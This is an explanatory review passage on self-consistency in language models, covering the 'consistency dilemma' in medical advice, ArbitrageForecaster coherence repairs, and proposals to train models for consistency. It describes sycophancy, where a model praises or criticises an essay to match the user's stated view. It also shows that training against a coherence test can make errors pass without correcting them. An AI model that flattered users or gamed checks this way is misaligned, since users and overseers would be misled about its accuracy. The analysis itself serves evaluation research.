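Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found the opposite relation in medicine, where the more self-consistent models repeated more known mistakes. They measured how closely a model agrees with its own work. In one test, the model produces something meant to meet a requirement, such as an example of a concept, and then judges in a separate prompt whether it does. In another test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to answer the new question. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

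The study tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. For the medical part, Mancoridis and Hitzig used a catalogue of mistakes that physicians had confirmed, and recorded how often each model repeated them. Across 440 combinations of model and medical concept, a 0.1 higher self-consistency score was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake (p = 0.036), after controlling for each model's accuracy on medical exam questions.

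The effective sample is much smaller than 440, because the relation comes from differences between only ten models. The relation also weakens substantially without one of the twelve tests, which checks whether a model will write and then endorse an answer supported by incomplete reasoning. Many of the catalogued mistakes involve similar gaps. For example, when advising how urgently a patient needs care, models often give broadly correct advice but leave out safety warnings or the signs that should prompt faster treatment. A model that overlooks such gaps would therefore tend to be more self-consistent and make more mistakes.

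Mancoridis and Hitzig also acknowledge that they haven't fully separated self-consistency from a tendency to say yes. A model that approves whatever it reads will often agree with its own answers, while a model that leaves out a warning and flags the omission on review will count as inconsistent, even though the review found a real error.

The study measures something different from the forecasting tests, so it doesn't contradict their results. A forecaster can't satisfy the product rule just by tending to agree, because it must give three probabilities in separate answers, and the product of two must equal the third. Agreement between a model's work and its review of that work is more like agreement across repeated samples, where Ding also found that the most self-consistent GPT-4.1 model was not the most accurate.

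### From a model to one of its answers

These comparisons don't directly show whether a particular forecast or answer is right. Suppose model A gets 90% of questions right and passes 90% of coherence tests, while model B scores 60% on both. The more coherent model is also more accurate. But if right and wrong answers pass equally often within each model, the detection rate and false-alarm rate are both 10% for A and both 40% for B. Once the tester knows which model gave an answer, a pass is then no evidence that the answer is right.

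A pass would still help a tester who didn't know which model had answered. If the two models were equally likely to have answered, the answer would have a 75% chance of being right before the test and 78% after a pass, because a pass makes it more likely that the answer came from A, the more accurate model. The pass gives no other evidence about whether that particular answer is right.

When Mancoridis and Hitzig tested their relation across concepts within the same model, the coefficient fell from 1.116 to 0.147, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.8. Knowing which concepts a model answered consistently about therefore didn't help predict where it would make mistakes, though the interval is wide enough to allow a moderate relation in either direction.

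Paleka and colleagues correlated averages for whole forecasters, so their figures don't show whether passing forecasts are more accurate than failing ones. To find out, a tester could calculate separate Brier scores for each forecaster's passing and failing forecasts. Even if the correlation is weak, a broken hard rule still proves an error.

### Making coherence the target

If coherent forecasters tend to be accurate, developers might hope to improve a forecaster by removing its contradictions. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. The program takes a question, generates one or more related questions, and gets a language model's forecasts for all of them. It then calculates the prices the trader would move those forecasts to and reports the price for the original question, which in the earlier negation example would be 0.449 instead of 0.5.

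This doesn't automatically make the new forecasts coherent, because the program repairs each question separately. Suppose a model gives a question 0.5, a paraphrase of it 0.6, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 0.7. The program combines the first two into about 0.55 and the last two into about 0.65, so the first question and its paraphrase still have different probabilities.

Repeating the process on its own output can shrink the remaining gap, but the number of model calls grows quickly. A single round with all ten rules takes 49 calls per question. Four nested rounds would take 49⁴, or nearly six million, at an estimated $2,500 per question even with the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini. The researchers therefore tried only three rules. The table shows the average size of the contradictions on news questions after four rounds. "Product rule" is the version with two events, and "total probability"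 is the rule that calculates p(A) from two conditional probabilities.

| Forecaster | Negation | Paraphrase | Product rule | All ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Repaired for negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Repaired for paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Repaired for both | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
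| Repaired for total probability | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every version became more coherent on the rules it targeted. Repairing negation cut the share of negation failures from 43% to 9%, but it more than doubled the average contradiction under the product rule and made the forecasts less accurate. Repairing total probability reduced the average contradiction under all ten rules and slightly improved accuracy. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method does not reliably improve accuracy, or coherence on rules it does not target.

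The difference probably comes from the related questions each repair uses. The repair is a kind of average, so it improves a forecast only if the forecast on the related question is good enough. If a model handles negated questions badly, averaging transfers those errors to the original forecast. The total-probability version instead uses forecasts about other events that may bear on the question, which can add information.

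In 2023, the team that tested the chess engine Leela got similar results with a simpler method. They told GPT-4 to first work out the opposite of each question and then answer both. Strong violations of the negation rule (gaps above 0.2) fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But strong violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% in the paraphrase test, and from 58.8% to 68.6% in a test of Bayes' rule.

The evidence for the improvement is stronger than the evidence for the harm. Strong violations fell from 19 to 5 on 175 negation pairs, while the rise from 13 to 18 on 104 sets of paraphrases could easily be chance. The older model GPT-3.5's violations on paraphrases also rose, from 30.8% to 41.3%, but it improved on Bayes' rule. At the least, improving one kind of coherence did not reliably improve the others.

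### Why a targeted test loses power

Training can remove a contradiction either by correcting the wrong answer or by changing other answers to fit it. A coherence test gives the same result either way. Suppose a developer runs a hard test on 1,000 sets of answers, of which 300 contain an error, and 150 of those 300 fail. The developer then trains the model against this test until only 30 sets fail. The table compares a model whose training corrected the other 120 sets with one whose training only made them coherent.

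| | Before training | Errors corrected | Errors made coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets with an error | 300 | 180 | 300 |
| Sets that fail the test | 150 | 30 | 30 |
| Detection rate | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Right before the test | 70% | 82% | 70% |
| Right after a pass | 82.4% | 84.5% | 72.2% |

The detection rate falls in both cases, because the remaining errors are mostly ones that pass. Before training, a pass doubles the odds that a set is right. Afterward, it multiplies them by only 1.2 if training corrected errors, or 1.1 if training made the errors coherent. A tester who sees the pass rate climb from 85% to 97% can't tell whether training corrected errors or only made them coherent, which would leave the model no more accurate than before.

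A held-out test, one not used in training, can distinguish training that corrected errors from training that only made them coherent. Suppose such a test catches half of all wrong sets, both before and after training, and that 150 sets fail it before training. After training, 90 sets would fail if training had corrected errors, and 150 would fail if it had only made them coherent. The test still catches half of the wrong sets because training never favoured wrong answers for passing it.

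Real coherence tests overlap, so a held-out test usually keeps only part of its power. When Paleka and colleagues repaired GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for negation, contradictions also shrank under four rules that the repair had not targeted, including paraphrase and implication, but accuracy declined. Holding out only the paraphrase test would have misled a tester about accuracy, although the product rule would have correctly signaled the problem. Holding out several kinds of rules is therefore useful.

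A held-out test also becomes less informative if developers repeatedly use it to choose between versions of a model, since they are then selecting for passes. As one remedy, Paleka and colleagues suggest generating new tests during training, with an opponent choosing those the model is likely to fail, much like the directed searches in the previous section. This makes it harder for a model to fit a fixed list of rules, but the tester still needs questions with known answers to tell whether accuracy has improved.

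### The case for training self-consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should nevertheless train models for self-consistency. Standard training scores each response separately, but some faults are visible only across several responses. For example, a model may praise an essay when the user claims to like it and criticise the same essay when the user claims to dislike it. Each reply may look reasonable alone, but together they show that the model is following the user's opinion, a fault known as sycophancy.

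Their proposal adds a term for consistency to the ordinary training objective. In its simplest form, training maximises:

ordinary score + λ × average consistency

Consistency is 0 when a set of answers satisfies the required relation and −1 when it doesn't, and λ sets its weight. This helps because developers can often check a relation without knowing the right answers. Pres and colleagues also argue that judging whether two responses fit together is easier than writing consistent ones. They point out that developers are running short of new text for training, so a signal that needs no additional human answers would be valuable.

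The ordinary score is essential because a forecaster can be consistent and still useless. Suppose the ordinary score is minus the Brier score, and the relation is the negation rule. On the news questions, GPT-4o-mini had a Brier score of 0.185 and failed 43% of negation tests, so its total is −0.185 − 0.43λ. A forecaster that always answers 0.5 never fails, so its total is −0.25. If λ is above about 0.15, the useless forecaster has the higher total. Pres and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend combining consistency with objectives based on correct answers or helpfulness, or limiting how much training can change the model. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models that researchers had built to study such faults.

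The consistency dilemma is not direct evidence against this proposal, because Mancoridis and Hitzig compared existing models and did not train any of them to be more consistent. Pres and colleagues also accept that consistency may sometimes reduce accuracy, but argue that a model that is more predictable and can explain its own behaviour may still be worth having.

For some of the proposed relations, there is little conflict between coherence and accuracy. If a model's medical advice changes with the user's irrelevant opinions, at least some of that advice is probably wrong, and training with both a consistency term and correct answers pushes the model towards the better version.

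The two papers come closer to a real disagreement over training a model on its judgements of its own work. Pres and colleagues list this as a use of self-consistency, and note that it depends on good work being easier to recognise than to produce. The medical results suggest that this isn't always true. If a model leaves a warning out of its advice and then approves the advice, training on that approval will reinforce the omission.

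To test how serious this is, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same data, add the consistency term for only one, and compare how often each repeats the mistakes that physicians have confirmed.
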